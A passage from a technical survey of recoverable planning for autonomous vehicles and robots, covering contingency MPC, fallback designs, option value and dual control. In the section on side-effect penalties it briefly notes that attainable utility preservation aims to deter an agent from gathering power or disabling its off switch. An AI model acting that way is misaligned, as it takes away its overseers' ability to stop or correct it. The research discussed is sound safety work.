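where τ(s, s′) is the first step at which the available information distinguishes s from s′. Until then the vehicle must act the same way in both. Drawn on paper, the plans form a tree with a shared trunk.

*Contingency MPC*, which Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes introduced for automated vehicles in 2019, has the smallest such tree, with one nominal path and one contingency path that share only the first action. The contingency might be an obstacle that suddenly appears. Sinha and colleagues point out that many planners of this kind assume perfect fault detection and no errors before the fault. Fallback-Safe MPC drops the second assumption. *Branching MPC* uses more scenarios, usually to represent what other drivers might do, and these can share actions beyond the first.

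Pek and Althoff instead use fail-safe trajectories. According to Zheng and colleagues, the method checks during driving that the vehicle still has a valid trajectory to a safe state within a limited time. It finds these trajectories by convex optimization, which is fast enough to run while the vehicle is moving, and does not have to compute the largest possible set of safe states. The guarantee assumes that other road users behave as modeled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If they don't, the fail-safe manoeuvre could cause a collision.

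### Faults that change how the vehicle moves

A fallback that assumes normal grip may be useless on ice. *SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one model of the vehicle's motion for the task and another for the fallback. It also requires a working fallback from every state along the nominal plan, whereas contingency MPC requires one only after the first action.

Searching for a fallback from each of these states is slow, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a route. SCRAMPPI instead solves a Hamilton–Jacobi problem for the fallback model and stores the result on a grid, so checking a state takes a single lookup. The planner generates random action sequences, simulates them with the nominal model and discards any that visit a state without a fallback. It averages the rest, giving more weight to those that score better on the planner's objective. An average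 of acceptable sequences is not always acceptable, so the planner checks the first action again before the vehicle applies it.

In one simulation, a robot crossed 100 cluttered areas, discovering the layout of each as it went. In another, a car drove 25 versions of a slippery bend with hidden ice and had to reach a shoulder with known grip if it began to slide.

| Planner | Maps completed | Mean time to goal on the maps | Bends completed | Bends completed after recovery began |
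|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 88% | 16.0 s | 12% | 3 of 25 |
| Contingency MPC | 84% | 23.1 s | 72% | 8 of 12 |
| Search from every state | 97% | 22.4 s | 80% | 20 of 24 |
| SCRAMPPI | 100% | 20.4 s | 100% | 23 of 23 |

The fallback model treated the whole bend as icy, so hidden ice could not make the stored result too optimistic. Contingency MPC used a different optimizer as well as a weaker fallback condition, so comparing it with SCRAMPPI does not isolate the effect of the condition. On the maps, contingency MPC did slightly worse than having no fallback at all. The comparison between SCRAMPPI and the searching planner is fairer because they generate nominal plans in much the same way. On the maps, SCRAMPPI needed about 50 ms per cycle and the searching planner 165 ms.

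SCRAMPPI also ran on a wheeled robot that had to stay within reach of a hiding place. An operator triggered the fallback in 20 of 40 trials, and each time the robot hid within the allowed 1.6 s.

The grid limits the method to simple models. The ice problem has five state variables and took 9.7 s to solve, so Srirangam and colleagues solved it once, before driving. The simulations had no disturbances, and the lookup treats the measured state as exact. In the ice simulation, recovery began as soon as the planned acceleration exceeded the available grip. A real car would have to detect the slide first, losing some of its room to recover in the meantime.

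### Other road users

A planner can also be wrong about what other drivers will do. If it prepares for everything they are physically able to do, it may hardly move in dense traffic. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate a smaller range of behaviour for each driver by drawing an ellipse around the driver's past accelerations and enlarging it when a new one falls outside. The nominal plan assumes that other cars keep their present velocity. The fallback avoids every place they could reach with accelerations inside their ellipses.

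The nominal plan and the fallback share their first five steps, or 0.4 s of a 4 s horizon. Yang and colleagues tested this on a recorded highway scene in which a car cuts in abruptly, using 33 runs with different starting gaps. Their planner averaged 19.3 m/s with no collisions. When both plans assumed constant velocity, the average was 19.9 m/s, but nine runs ended in a collision. Preparing for accelerations of up to 3 m/s² prevented every collision but cut the average to 15.8 m/s. An earlier method with learned ranges but only one plan also had no collisions, and averaged 14.3 m/s. Much of the gain in speed therefore comes from letting the nominal plan differ from the fallback.

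The guarantee is weakest at the start. The software initially assumed forward accelerations of at most 0.2 m/s², which move a car 0.4 m from its predicted position in 2 s. An acceleration of 3 m/s² moves it 6 m. The ellipse grows only after a driver does something new, and the proof assumes that it doesn't grow during the planning horizon. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the first sudden manoeuvre, which is often the most dangerous one. The 33 runs of this one scene had no collisions, which is reassuring but still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9%.

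Two automated vehicles create a further problem, because each might plan to stop in the same place. Studt and Schildbach (2026), in *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing*, give each vehicle a region of its own, large enough for one more action followed by a full stop. The region is a circle of radius

R = r + ½(v + v⁺)Δt + (v⁺)²/(2b),

where r is the vehicle's radius, v its speed, v⁺ the highest speed it could reach in one step of length Δt, and b its braking deceleration. In their simulation the largest radius was 3.25 m. A vehicle must therefore see at least 6.5 m, or two regions could overlap before either vehicle detected the other. When regions do overlap, each vehicle stays on its own side of a line fixed while they were still apart.

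The circle shrinks as a vehicle slows down, which would break the earlier proof because the old fallback might no longer fit. The planner therefore requires the rest of the fallback at each future step to fit inside the circle the vehicle will have then. Fifty simulated vehicles crossed an intersection this way without communicating, and none collided. The closest pair came within 1.03 m of each other, measured between centres, and would have touched at 0.8 m. The proof assumes that the motion models are exact and that each vehicle detects every other vehicle nearby. It also assumes that all vehicles follow the scheme, so it does not cover a human driver who crosses the line.

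### One shared action or a tree of futures

| Method | What it adds | What it costs or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback-Safe MPC | A fallback that works without the failed sensor | Wide safety margins; an alarm by the first large error |
| Contingency MPC | A second plan for one sudden change | Usually, immediate and correct detection |
| Branching MPC | A different response to each possible future | Computation that grows with the number of branches |
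| Fail-safe trajectories | A verified way to a safe state during driving | Other road users behave as modeled |
| SCRAMPPI | Separate motion models, and a fallback from every planned state | A model with few state variables; an accurate state |
| Learned reachable sets | Less caution around predictable drivers | Drivers stay within the range seen so far |
| Limited-sensing contingency MPC | Safety among vehicles that do not communicate | Exact models; every vehicle follows the scheme |

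One shared action is enough for safety if the same fallback handles every expected fault and the alarm comes within one step of the fault. The planner doesn't need a separate branch for each time a fault might occur, because it prepares a new fallback before every later action.

The longer the relevant information takes to arrive, the more steps the plans must share. Suppose the car at the crest needs a full second to recognize an obstacle after it comes into view. At v m/s, the car travels v metres before braking, and the highest safe speed with 15 m of sight falls from 11.3 to 8.2 m/s. Sharing too many steps can also slow the car unnecessarily. When Yang and colleagues made the plans share 20 steps or more, their car slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear.

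A longer shared segment does not make up for an undetected sensor fault, because the controller keeps replanning from the bad estimate and may take actions that differ from the ones it checked.

Sharing only one action between the nominal plan and the fallback can also make the car drive poorly. The planner doesn't account for the fallback in the later part of the nominal plan, so it may head for a place where it will have to brake hard, much as the car with a separate safety filter did at the crest. SCRAMPPI and the crest planner avoid this without a full tree by requiring a fallback from every planned state.

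A tree is worth the extra computation when the right response depends on something the system will learn soon. In the earlier example, an obstacle is in either the left or the right half of the lane and too close for braking, so no single swerve is safe. But if the sensors will show which half it is in after 0.4 s, and the car will still have room to swerve then, it can brake for 0.4 s and swerve to the free side. A tree with two branches can find this plan, whereas a planner with one fallback path would treat the state as unrecoverable. The fallback policies that Sinha and colleagues use for linear systems would miss the plan too, because they only make corrections around one central path.

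Trees get large quickly. With two modes and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences if the mode can change at every step, but only 11 if it starts normal and can change at most once. Three drivers who may each yield or go give eight combinations. Zheng and colleagues find that researchers mostly use prepared fail-safe responses for faults inside the vehicle and increasingly use trees for interactions with other road users. This division makes sense because the best response to a brake failure is much the same whenever it happens, whereas the best response to another driver depends on what that driver does.

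### When the fallback ignores the task

A fallback designed only for safety can waste a lot of progress. For example, a robot may stop in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues measure this loss as *recovery regret*. For each state where the safety filter intervenes, they calculate how much the fallback's action reduces the best total reward possible from that state. If the best route would earn 10 points and stopping first allows at most 7, the regret is 3. They then average over all the states the robot visits, counting zero where the filter does not intervene.

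Their reply is to keep the old fallback as a test of safety while looking for a better action. When the learned policy proposes an unsafe action, a planner searches for a sequence of n + 1 actions, a₀ to aₙ, that maximizes

Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. The first part is the reward along the way, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second is the learned policy's own estimate Q of the reward after that. Every state in the sequence must be one from which the old fallback would still work. If the search finds nothing, the robot uses the old fallback.

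On 13 simulated tasks, the trained policies triggered the filter 76% less often than with ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% more reward, partly because the learned policy trains on the planner's detours and so learns to avoid obstacles on its own. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the regret shrinks exponentially as the search looks further ahead, although the computation the search needs grows exponentially too.

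Studt and Schildbach use a less demanding remedy. Their planner penalizes the distance between the fallback's stopping point and the destination, so a vehicle that has to stop tends to do so further along its route.

Neither remedy removes the need for a simple fallback after a sensor fault. The detour planner assumes that it has the true state and can predict the result of every action exactly. That is reasonable when the learned policy has made a poor choice but the sensors are working. If the camera lens has misted over, though, the planner would look for a way around the obstacle using the same wrong picture of the road. A detour also keeps the car moving for longer than stopping would, so the car relies on its state estimate for longer. A designer can use the detour when the monitor reports healthy sensors and otherwise switch to the fallback that works without the camera.

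## Weighing recoverability against the action that looks best

Keeping a system recoverable usually reduces its performance even when nothing goes wrong. For example, a car that slows down before the crest of a hill loses time, although the road beyond is probably empty. A planner therefore needs a rule for deciding when keeping a fallback is worth the lost performance, and the common rules can give different answers to the same problem.

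### One decision worked through

Suppose a system can commit to its preferred action now, or take a slightly worse action that keeps a fallback open. Committing has a value of 10 if the world model is right and −100 if it is wrong. Keeping the fallback open has a value of 8 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, because the system detects the error in time and falls back.

Expected-case planning treats the model as right, compares 10 with 8, and commits. It would do so however likely an error was. If p is the chance that the model is wrong, the true averages are

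commit: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

keep the fallback open: 8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p.

With a 5% chance of error, committing averages 4.5 and keeping the fallback open averages 7.6. The two averages are equal when the chance of error is 2/102, or about 2%.

This break-even point depends on how reliably the system notices its errors. Suppose it misses a fraction m of them and loses 100 each time. The break-even chance is then

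p = 2 / (102 − 100m).

Missing a fifth of errors raises it to about 2.4%, and missing half raises it to 3.8%. If the system misses every error, nothing triggers the fallback, so it is never worth having.

The calculation also requires an accurate value of p. If the system believes the chance of error is 1% when it is really 3%, it commits and averages 6.7, when keeping the fallback open would have averaged about 7.8. Underestimating p can lose far more than overestimating it. Unnecessary caution never loses more than 2 per decision, but if the true chance of error were 20%, committing would average −12 and keeping the fallback open 6.4. A designer who doubts the 1% figure can account for that doubt in the system's estimate. If 1% and 5% seem equally plausible, the system should use their average, 3%, and it will then keep the fallback open.

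Small risks also add up. At a true 1% chance of error, committing has the higher average, 8.9 against 7.9, but a system that commits 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of failing at least once, if errors occur independently. Committing is still better on average if the system can continue after a failure, but not if a failure ends its work. Suppose the loss of 100 covers only the damage, and a wrecked system gains nothing afterwards. A system that always commits then gets through only about 63 of its 100 decisions on average and gains about 564 in total, while one that always keeps its fallback gains 792.

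### Quasi-option value

Even a planner with a correct 5% estimate of the chance of error can commit when it should wait, if it doesn't account for the information it would gain by waiting. Suppose the cautious action is to wait, then either continue or retreat. Continuing is worth 8 if the model is right and −100 if it is wrong, and retreating is worth 0 either way.

A planner that expects to learn nothing has to pick the second step in advance. Continuing averages 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6, which beats retreating, so the planner values waiting at 2.6. Committing at once is worth 4.5, so it commits. A planner that expects to see any error before the second step values waiting at 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.6, so it waits. Both planners use the same belief and payoffs, so the difference of 5 in the value of waiting comes entirely from expecting to learn.

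Economists call this difference *quasi-option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in 1974, as did Claude Henry in the same year, to analyse irreversible decisions such as developing wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If B(a, θ) is the later payoff of action a when the unknown fact is θ, the quasi-option value is

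E[max over a of B(a, θ)] − max over a of E[B(a, θ)].

In the first term the planner learns θ before choosing, while in the second it chooses using averages alone. The first term can't be smaller, because a planner that has learned θ can still make the choice it would have made without knowing θ. This holds even if the planner isn't risk-averse. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the second term even when they could have waited for more information.

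A planner that averages over its whole belief and accounts for future observations values open options correctly, so it needs no extra bonus for flexibility. It goes wrong if its belief is poor or if it plans as though it will learn nothing.

In robotics, the standard framework for the full calculation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The planner updates its belief for every action and every observation that might follow, then plans again from there. The number of cases grows very fast. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, estimate that a robot crossing a kitchen in 20 steps has at least 10²¹ possible plans. Some planners save time by assuming that the most likely observation will occur. In the worked decision, the most likely observation after waiting is that nothing is wrong, so this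 assumption removes the reason to wait.

A high value of learning does not by itself justify waiting. With a 1% chance of error, learning is worth 1 to a system that waits, but committing is still better by about 1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that Fisher had treated as equivalent. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, while the option value used in investment theory is the net gain from being able to wait. At a 5% chance of error, the quasi-option value is 5 and the option value is 3.1, the difference between 7.6 for waiting and 4.5 for committing.

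The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. It also reports that few studies have measured the size of the effect. In one study of Costa Rican forests, quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Similarly, a designer's estimate of the loss from a failure may matter more than an allowance for missed errors. If that loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even chance falls from 2% to 0.2%, a much larger change than missing a fifth of errors produces.

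### Constraints, penalties and worst cases

Engineers often don't trust their estimates of probabilities and losses enough to average over them, so they build recoverability into the problem another way. The table applies the main rules to the worked decision, assuming the system detects every error in time.

| Rule | 0.5% chance of error | 1.5% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on the estimate | Commit | Commit | Commit |
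| Average over the belief, ignoring learning | Commit | Commit | Commit |
| Average over the belief, including learning | Commit | Commit | Keep open |
| Allow at most a 1% chance of failure | Commit | Keep open | Keep open |
| Ignore learning, but subtract 5 for committing | Keep open | Keep open | Keep open |
| Require recoverability in every case | Keep open | Keep open | Keep open |
| Choose the best worst case | Keep open | Keep open | Keep open |

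A *hard constraint* forbids any action that would make the system unrecoverable in even one state it considers possible. The planners in the previous section that require a fallback at every step work this way. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it still holds when the system's probability estimates are wrong. Janson and colleagues let their robot use prior information about where obstacles are likely to be, but only to choose among actions that are safe wherever the obstacles turn out to be. If that information is wrong, the robot may take a slower route, but it won't collide as long as its sensing is accurate.

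Under a hard constraint, the system gives up 2 on every decision, even if the chance of error is one in a million. That is defensible when no benefit could justify a failure, or when nobody can estimate its probability. The designer also has to specify what must stay recoverable. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. A literal ban on irreversible actions would stop a drone from using its battery. Designers can avoid this problem with a recovery set, which lists the states the system must be able to reach.

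A *chance constraint* permits failure up to a stated probability. It makes sense when a regulator or operator has chosen an acceptable risk and there is enough data to estimate the actual risk. It doesn't weigh risk against benefit, so with a limit of 1%, the system may accept a 0.9% chance of disaster for almost no gain. The system can also violate the constraint without any sign of it if its estimate is wrong. If it estimates the risk at 1% and the true risk is 3%, it runs three times the permitted risk while appearing to comply.

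Limiting the risk of a whole mission requires a much stricter limit on the risk of each step. In *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing*, Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2025) require a simulated lander to have at least a 95% chance of finishing in its target region. Over 20 steps, each step must therefore have about a 99.7% chance of success (0.95^(1/20)). All 100 test landings succeeded, partly because the method deliberately overestimates the disturbances.

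A *penalty* lowers the score of an action that gives up the fallback. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, shows that the right penalty can correct a planner that ignores learning. This "shadow tax" equals the expected loss from cases where the planner later wants to reverse its decision but can't. In the worked decision, the tax is 100p, where p is the chance of error, so it is 5 when p is 5% and 1 when p is 1%.

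A fixed penalty on committing cannot do the same job. A planner that ignores learning always rates waiting and continuing about 2 below committing, so any penalty above 2 makes it wait however small the risk, while a penalty of 1 lets it commit at any chance of error up to about 8%. If a planner already accounts for learning, adding even the correct penalty counts the benefit of learning twice and would lower the break-even chance of error from 2% to 1%. Penalties are most defensible for planners that cannot look ahead, if the designer can adjust them as the estimated risk changes.

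Sometimes no penalty produces the behaviour the designer wants. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that can pick up a cup with either hand. Each hand has a 10% chance of hitting the shelf, but the left succeeds 90% of the time and the right 85%. The left hand therefore has the higher average reward, whatever the reward for success and the penalty for a collision. A 20% limit on the overall chance of collision also permits using the left hand.

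If the robot uses the left hand and then doesn't see a cup in it, however, the chance that it has hit the shelf is 28%. Wang and colleagues require the chance of collision to stay below 20%, and the chance of success to end above 80%, whatever the robot observes. Only using the right hand meets both requirements. It doesn't make collisions any rarer, but it prevents the robot from ending up too unsure of what has happened. That is useful if the next action depends on knowing, but the right hand is a poor choice if the only concern is how often the robot hits the shelf.

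*Worst-case planning* picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It suits systems whose possible errors have known, tight bounds, or that face a real opponent. In the worked decision, the worst outcome is −100 for committing and 0 for keeping the fallback open, so the rule keeps it open. But if the system might miss an error, both actions have a worst outcome of −100. If the system can also do nothing, for a payoff of 0, worst-case planning always chooses that, even if the chance of a missed error is one in a billion.

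### When caution stops the system

Worst-case planners can fail to act partly because they ignore future observations. Elango, Sarsılmaz and Açıkmeşe note in *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (2025) that worst-case controllers often find no acceptable plan when they look for one sequence of actions that works against every disturbance. Controllers that plan a separate response to each disturbance avoid this. Kamath and colleagues likewise warn that robust plans made without feedback can be too conservative to use. Planners that average over possibilities instead take too much risk when they ignore future observations.

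In other cases, no available action satisfies the constraint. Suppose the chance of error is 10%, the system misses a fifth of errors, and the limit on failure is 1%. Committing fails 10% of the time and keeping the fallback open fails 2% of the time, so both exceed the limit. The designer has to decide beforehand what the system should do in that situation. Taking the action with the lowest risk is a reasonable default, and the filter that Zhang and colleagues trained for a humanoid robot does something similar.

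Waiting can also be dangerous, which a rule that counts only the risks of acting would miss. A car that stops in a traffic lane to be safe may be hit from behind. Suppose that keeping the fallback open adds its own chance of losing 100. If the chance of a model error is 5%, committing becomes the better choice once that added risk exceeds about 2.9%. If the chance of a model error is 3%, the threshold falls to 1%.

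The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids irrecoverable spending, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes eliminates the opportunity to act. It argues that delay can be better only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will become more valuable.

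A planner can often choose how far to go, rather than just whether to act or wait. Graham-Tomasi studies a planner that can develop any fraction of a piece of land, with diminishing returns, and will learn the land's true value before a second round of development. In the first round, the planner develops no more than it would if it expected to learn nothing, and usually less, but it need not stop. Similarly, a car can slow down without stopping. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Graham-Tomasi's result fails when decision makers are very reluctant to exchange benefits now for benefits later.

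### Keeping several targets within reach

Because probabilities are hard to get right, some planners directly measure how many options remain open. Elango and colleagues take the example of a spacecraft landing on unfamiliar ground. The craft cannot see small hazards until it is close, and by then it may be unable to reach another site. Their method, *deferred-decision trajectory optimization*, keeps as many candidate targets as possible reachable for as long as possible.

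Let J_k be the set of targets the vehicle could still reach from its position at step k. The planner chooses the path that maximizes

|J₁| + |J₂| + … + |J_N|,

where |J_k| is the number of targets in the set. In the best solution, a target that drops out never returns. The paths therefore form a tree, with a shared trunk and a branch to each target. The last moment at which a target is still reachable is its *branch time*.

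Computing the reachable sets is impractical for most vehicles. Elango and colleagues prove that the planner can instead compute one path to each target and make those paths coincide for as long as possible. They also limit the resources, such as fuel, that each path can use, because a vehicle that keeps postponing its choice can run out. In a simulated quadrotor flight with four targets, choosing all the branches together postponed the decisions longer than dropping one target at a time, but the second approach let the designer rank the targets by preference.

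Suppose a drone will land in 10 s. It is midway between two pads 40 m apart and can move sideways at up to 4 m/s. If it heads steadily for one pad at 2 m/s, it can no longer reach the other after 3.3 s. Staying in the middle keeps both pads reachable until 5 s.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar difference for a simulated lander under lunar gravity. The lander started 635 m up, roughly midway between two sites 1.7 km apart. When it committed to one site at the start, the other was out of reach within 21 s. When it deferred the choice, it could still reach both at that time. Their method computes in advance the states from which the lander can reach each site, then keeps it in states from which it can reach both for as long as possible.

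*HALO* (Hayner, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) replenishes the list of candidate landing sites during the descent. Its planner keeps a minimum number of sites under consideration and requests more from the perception software when it has room for them. At each branch point, the planner compares the site it is about to drop with the others, and switches to that site if its score is now the best.

These methods do not need an estimate of how likely each site is to be unsafe, so they are useful when that probability is unknown. But they rely on the number of sites, which does not show whether the same problem could affect all of them. Four sites covered by the same dust offer less protection than two on different ground. Deferring the choice also does not help if the sensors will not reveal the hazard before the branch time.

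An error in the motion model can do more harm. Suppose the drone's true sideways speed is only 3 m/s. If it waits in the middle until 5 s, as its model allows, it can cover only 15 m of the 20 m it needs in the time left, and it misses both pads. If it had headed for one pad at the start, at 2 m/s, it would have landed safely. Kamath and colleagues can reduce this risk by computing the sets with an allowance for known disturbances, but the method would still fail if the drone lost more thrust than that allowance covers.

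### Measuring what the system can still do

Researchers who study side effects in reinforcement learning have tried to measure open options without listing targets. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compare the agent's current state with the state it would be in if it had done nothing. The penalty is

(1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0),

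where s is the current state, s′ is the do-nothing state, and the sum runs over every possible state y. R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 for impossible to 1. If breaking a vase makes half of all states unreachable and leaves the others as easy to reach as before, the penalty is up to 0.5.

*Relative reachability* treats all states alike, including those in the failure set. Losing access to a safe parking place counts no more than losing access to an irrelevant arrangement of furniture. The method also relies on the world model to determine what the agent can reach. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can mend the vase, the agent receives little or no penalty for breaking it.

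*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), measures the ability to achieve goals instead. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can even be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The penalty for action a is proportional to

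Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Because the measure uses an absolute value, it penalizes gaining abilities as much as losing them. This is meant to discourage an agent from gathering power or disabling its off switch, but it can work against recoverability. If a car is heading for a wall and "nothing" means carrying on, braking gets a large penalty because it preserves many abilities that doing nothing would destroy. To use the measure for recoverability, a designer would need to compare actions against a safe default. Errors in the Q values matter too, since values learned on dry roads may show no loss of ability when the agent drives too fast on ice.

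Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) comes closer to the definition of recoverability used here. Their agent explores an environment whose dynamics it doesn't fully know. It may follow an exploration plan only if some return policy would bring it back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, averaged over its belief about the dynamics.

Using one return policy for the whole belief matters. In one of their examples, the agent knows that a way back exists, but the way back is equally likely to be in either of two directions. No single policy that commits to one direction is more than 50% likely to work, so the agent shouldn't go. A planner that checked each possibility separately would find a way back in both and let the agent leave. The obstacle in one half of the lane posed the same problem.

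Returnability has the weaknesses of a chance constraint. An agent that can return in 95% of the worlds in its belief and is trapped in the other 5% has the same average as one with a 5% risk of failing to return in every world. But in a world where the agent is trapped, trying again will not help. The average also doesn't account for worlds the belief leaves out. Finally, the starting state has to be a safe place to stay, so a robot that can always return to the middle of a road is returnable but not recoverable.

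## Choosing between finding out and making the answer matter less

It may be unclear whether the road is dry or slick as a car approaches the crest. The car can brake firmly for a moment while the road ahead is still clear and measure how quickly it slows, which shows how much room it needs to stop. Or it can slow to 8 m/s, from which it can stop within 15 m on either surface. Slowing down doesn't measure the grip, but it lets the same fallback work in both cases. Both options take time, and in other systems they use fuel or battery. In the commit-or-wait decision, waiting was enough to reveal an error, so the system never had to choose how to use a limited reserve.

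### Actions that both steer and inform

*Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced *dual control*, in which an action both moves a system and produces measurements that show how the system behaves. The best action for one purpose may be poor for the other.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, reduce the problem to one line:

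y = θu + e,

where u is the input, y the measured result, θ an unknown constant and e random noise with a variance of 1. If the controller's uncertainty about θ has variance P, one measurement reduces it to

P / (1 + Pu²).

A larger input gives more information about θ, and an input of zero gives none. Suppose the estimate of θ is 1, with a variance of 4, and the target for y is 1. A controller that treats the estimate as certain applies an input of 1, which incidentally cuts the variance to 0.8. A *cautious* controller, which minimizes the expected squared error of this one step, applies only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which cuts the variance only to about 3.4.

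If θ also drifts, such small inputs may not provide enough information to offset the growing uncertainty, and the controller then makes them even smaller at every step. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of university course slides, calls this the turn-off phenomenon and advises against cautious controllers for systems that vary over time. The car has a similar problem. It responds to light braking the same way on dry and slick roads, so braking lightly every time never shows whether it could make an emergency stop.

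An optimal dual controller weighs an input's immediate effect on performance against the value of the information it will produce. Calculating that balance is hard even for the one-line model, which generally has no exact formula for later performance. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit solution for a class of single-input linear systems, assuming that an opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. The controller adds a random component to its input while data are scarce, then acts as if its estimate were certain. A random input that is harmless in open space can push a vehicle into a nearby wall, so a vehicle that experiments also needs a safety check.

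### Planners that see no value in information

A planner that solves the full POMDP, the framework for planning over beliefs, needs no special rule for experiments. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, treat actions that change the world and actions that gather information alike, because both affect how well the system can do later. To avoid the full calculation, many planners use a shortcut called QMDP, which goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It scores action a under belief b as

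Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly with full knowledge of the state. QMDP therefore assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, whatever the system does. A planner that expects to get the answer free has no reason to pay for it.

A standard test is the tiger problem, which appears in Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a reward. The agent can listen before opening a door, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the tiger −100 and each attempt to listen −1, and the agent can also wait without penalty. When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, QMDP values opening a door at −45, listening at 9 and waiting at 10. The agent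 therefore waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step. If it couldn't wait, QMDP would choose listening, but only because that would be the least penalized way to put off opening a door. An agent that listens until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, then opens the other door, earns about 5.2 on average.

*Hindsight optimization*, another shortcut, assumes the opposite, that uncertainty about the state can never change. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that a planner using either shortcut assigns no value to the information an action would provide.

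Sutton and Barto add that QMDP can work surprisingly well. That is plausible when information arrives anyway, as it does from a camera that is always on. But QMDP would not make a detour towards a beacon just to get better position measurements. QMDP is also too optimistic, since its value is an upper bound on what the system can achieve, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes. If an obstacle were in one half of the lane and the system did not know which, QMDP would carry on towards it, because the method assumes that the obstacle's position will be known one step later.

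Some information is worthless, though. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) describes a planner that computes a quantity like quasi-option value over many steps and skips observations where it is small. The paper points out that two observations can produce very different beliefs that still call for the same policy, in which case the observation doesn't matter to the decision. For example, at 8 m/s the car at the crest doesn't need to know the road's grip to stop in time.

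### A mine robot with little battery left

Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, study systems that can deliberately make an uncertainty matter less instead of resolving it. In their example, a rescue robot is 200 m underground with 14% of its battery left, and its sensors give conflicting readings that could mean a methane leak or smoke from a fire. Identifying the gas with a chromatograph and forcing open the ventilation doors would each use about 6% of the battery, so the robot can't do both and still reach the surface. Guo and Wang assume that ventilation clears the shaft in either case, so after opening the doors the robot could leave by the main shaft without learning what was in the air.

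The system can find out which fault has occurred (*distinguishing*) or reach a state from which one fallback works for every fault still possible (*homogenizing*). A fallback is acceptable for a fault if it works from the state in which the system starts it, so the system's actions can change which fallbacks are acceptable for which faults.

The system must begin its fallback before any of the possible faults runs out of acceptable ones. Guo and Wang call the whole problem *last-chance policy identification*, and define the smallest starting reserve that makes it solvable as

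B*_δ = inf { b ≥ 0 : E*(b) ≤ δ }.

Here δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and E*(b) is the lowest failure probability that any strategy can guarantee with a reserve of at least b, whichever fault is present. If the reserve is below B*_δ, neither distinguishing nor homogenizing can guarantee a failure probability of δ or less.

When every cost is known and every test gives a definite answer, a recursion gives the exact minimum for recovering without any risk of failure:

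B*(C, v) = min { min over d of r(v, d),  min over a of max over o of [c(v, a, o) + B*(C_o, v_o)] }.

C is the set of faults still possible, and v is the system's current state. The first term is the smallest reserve r needed for a fallback d that works for every fault in C, or infinity if no fallback does. In the second term, the system takes an action a, observes the outcome o and uses c of its reserve. It then faces the same problem from the new state v_o, with only the faults C_o that fit the outcome. The formula takes the maximum over outcomes because the reserve must cover the outcome that needs the most. A homogenizing action may leave C unchanged, but it takes the system to a state where the first term is finite.

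The following costs are invented to illustrate the calculation. After the chromatograph has used 6% of the battery, the right fallback costs another 5% for methane or 9% for smoke. After the doors have used 6%, leaving by the main shaft costs 7% in either case. At the start, no single fallback works for both. The two routes need

identify the gas: 6 + max(5, 9) = 15%

open the doors: 6 + 7 = 13%.

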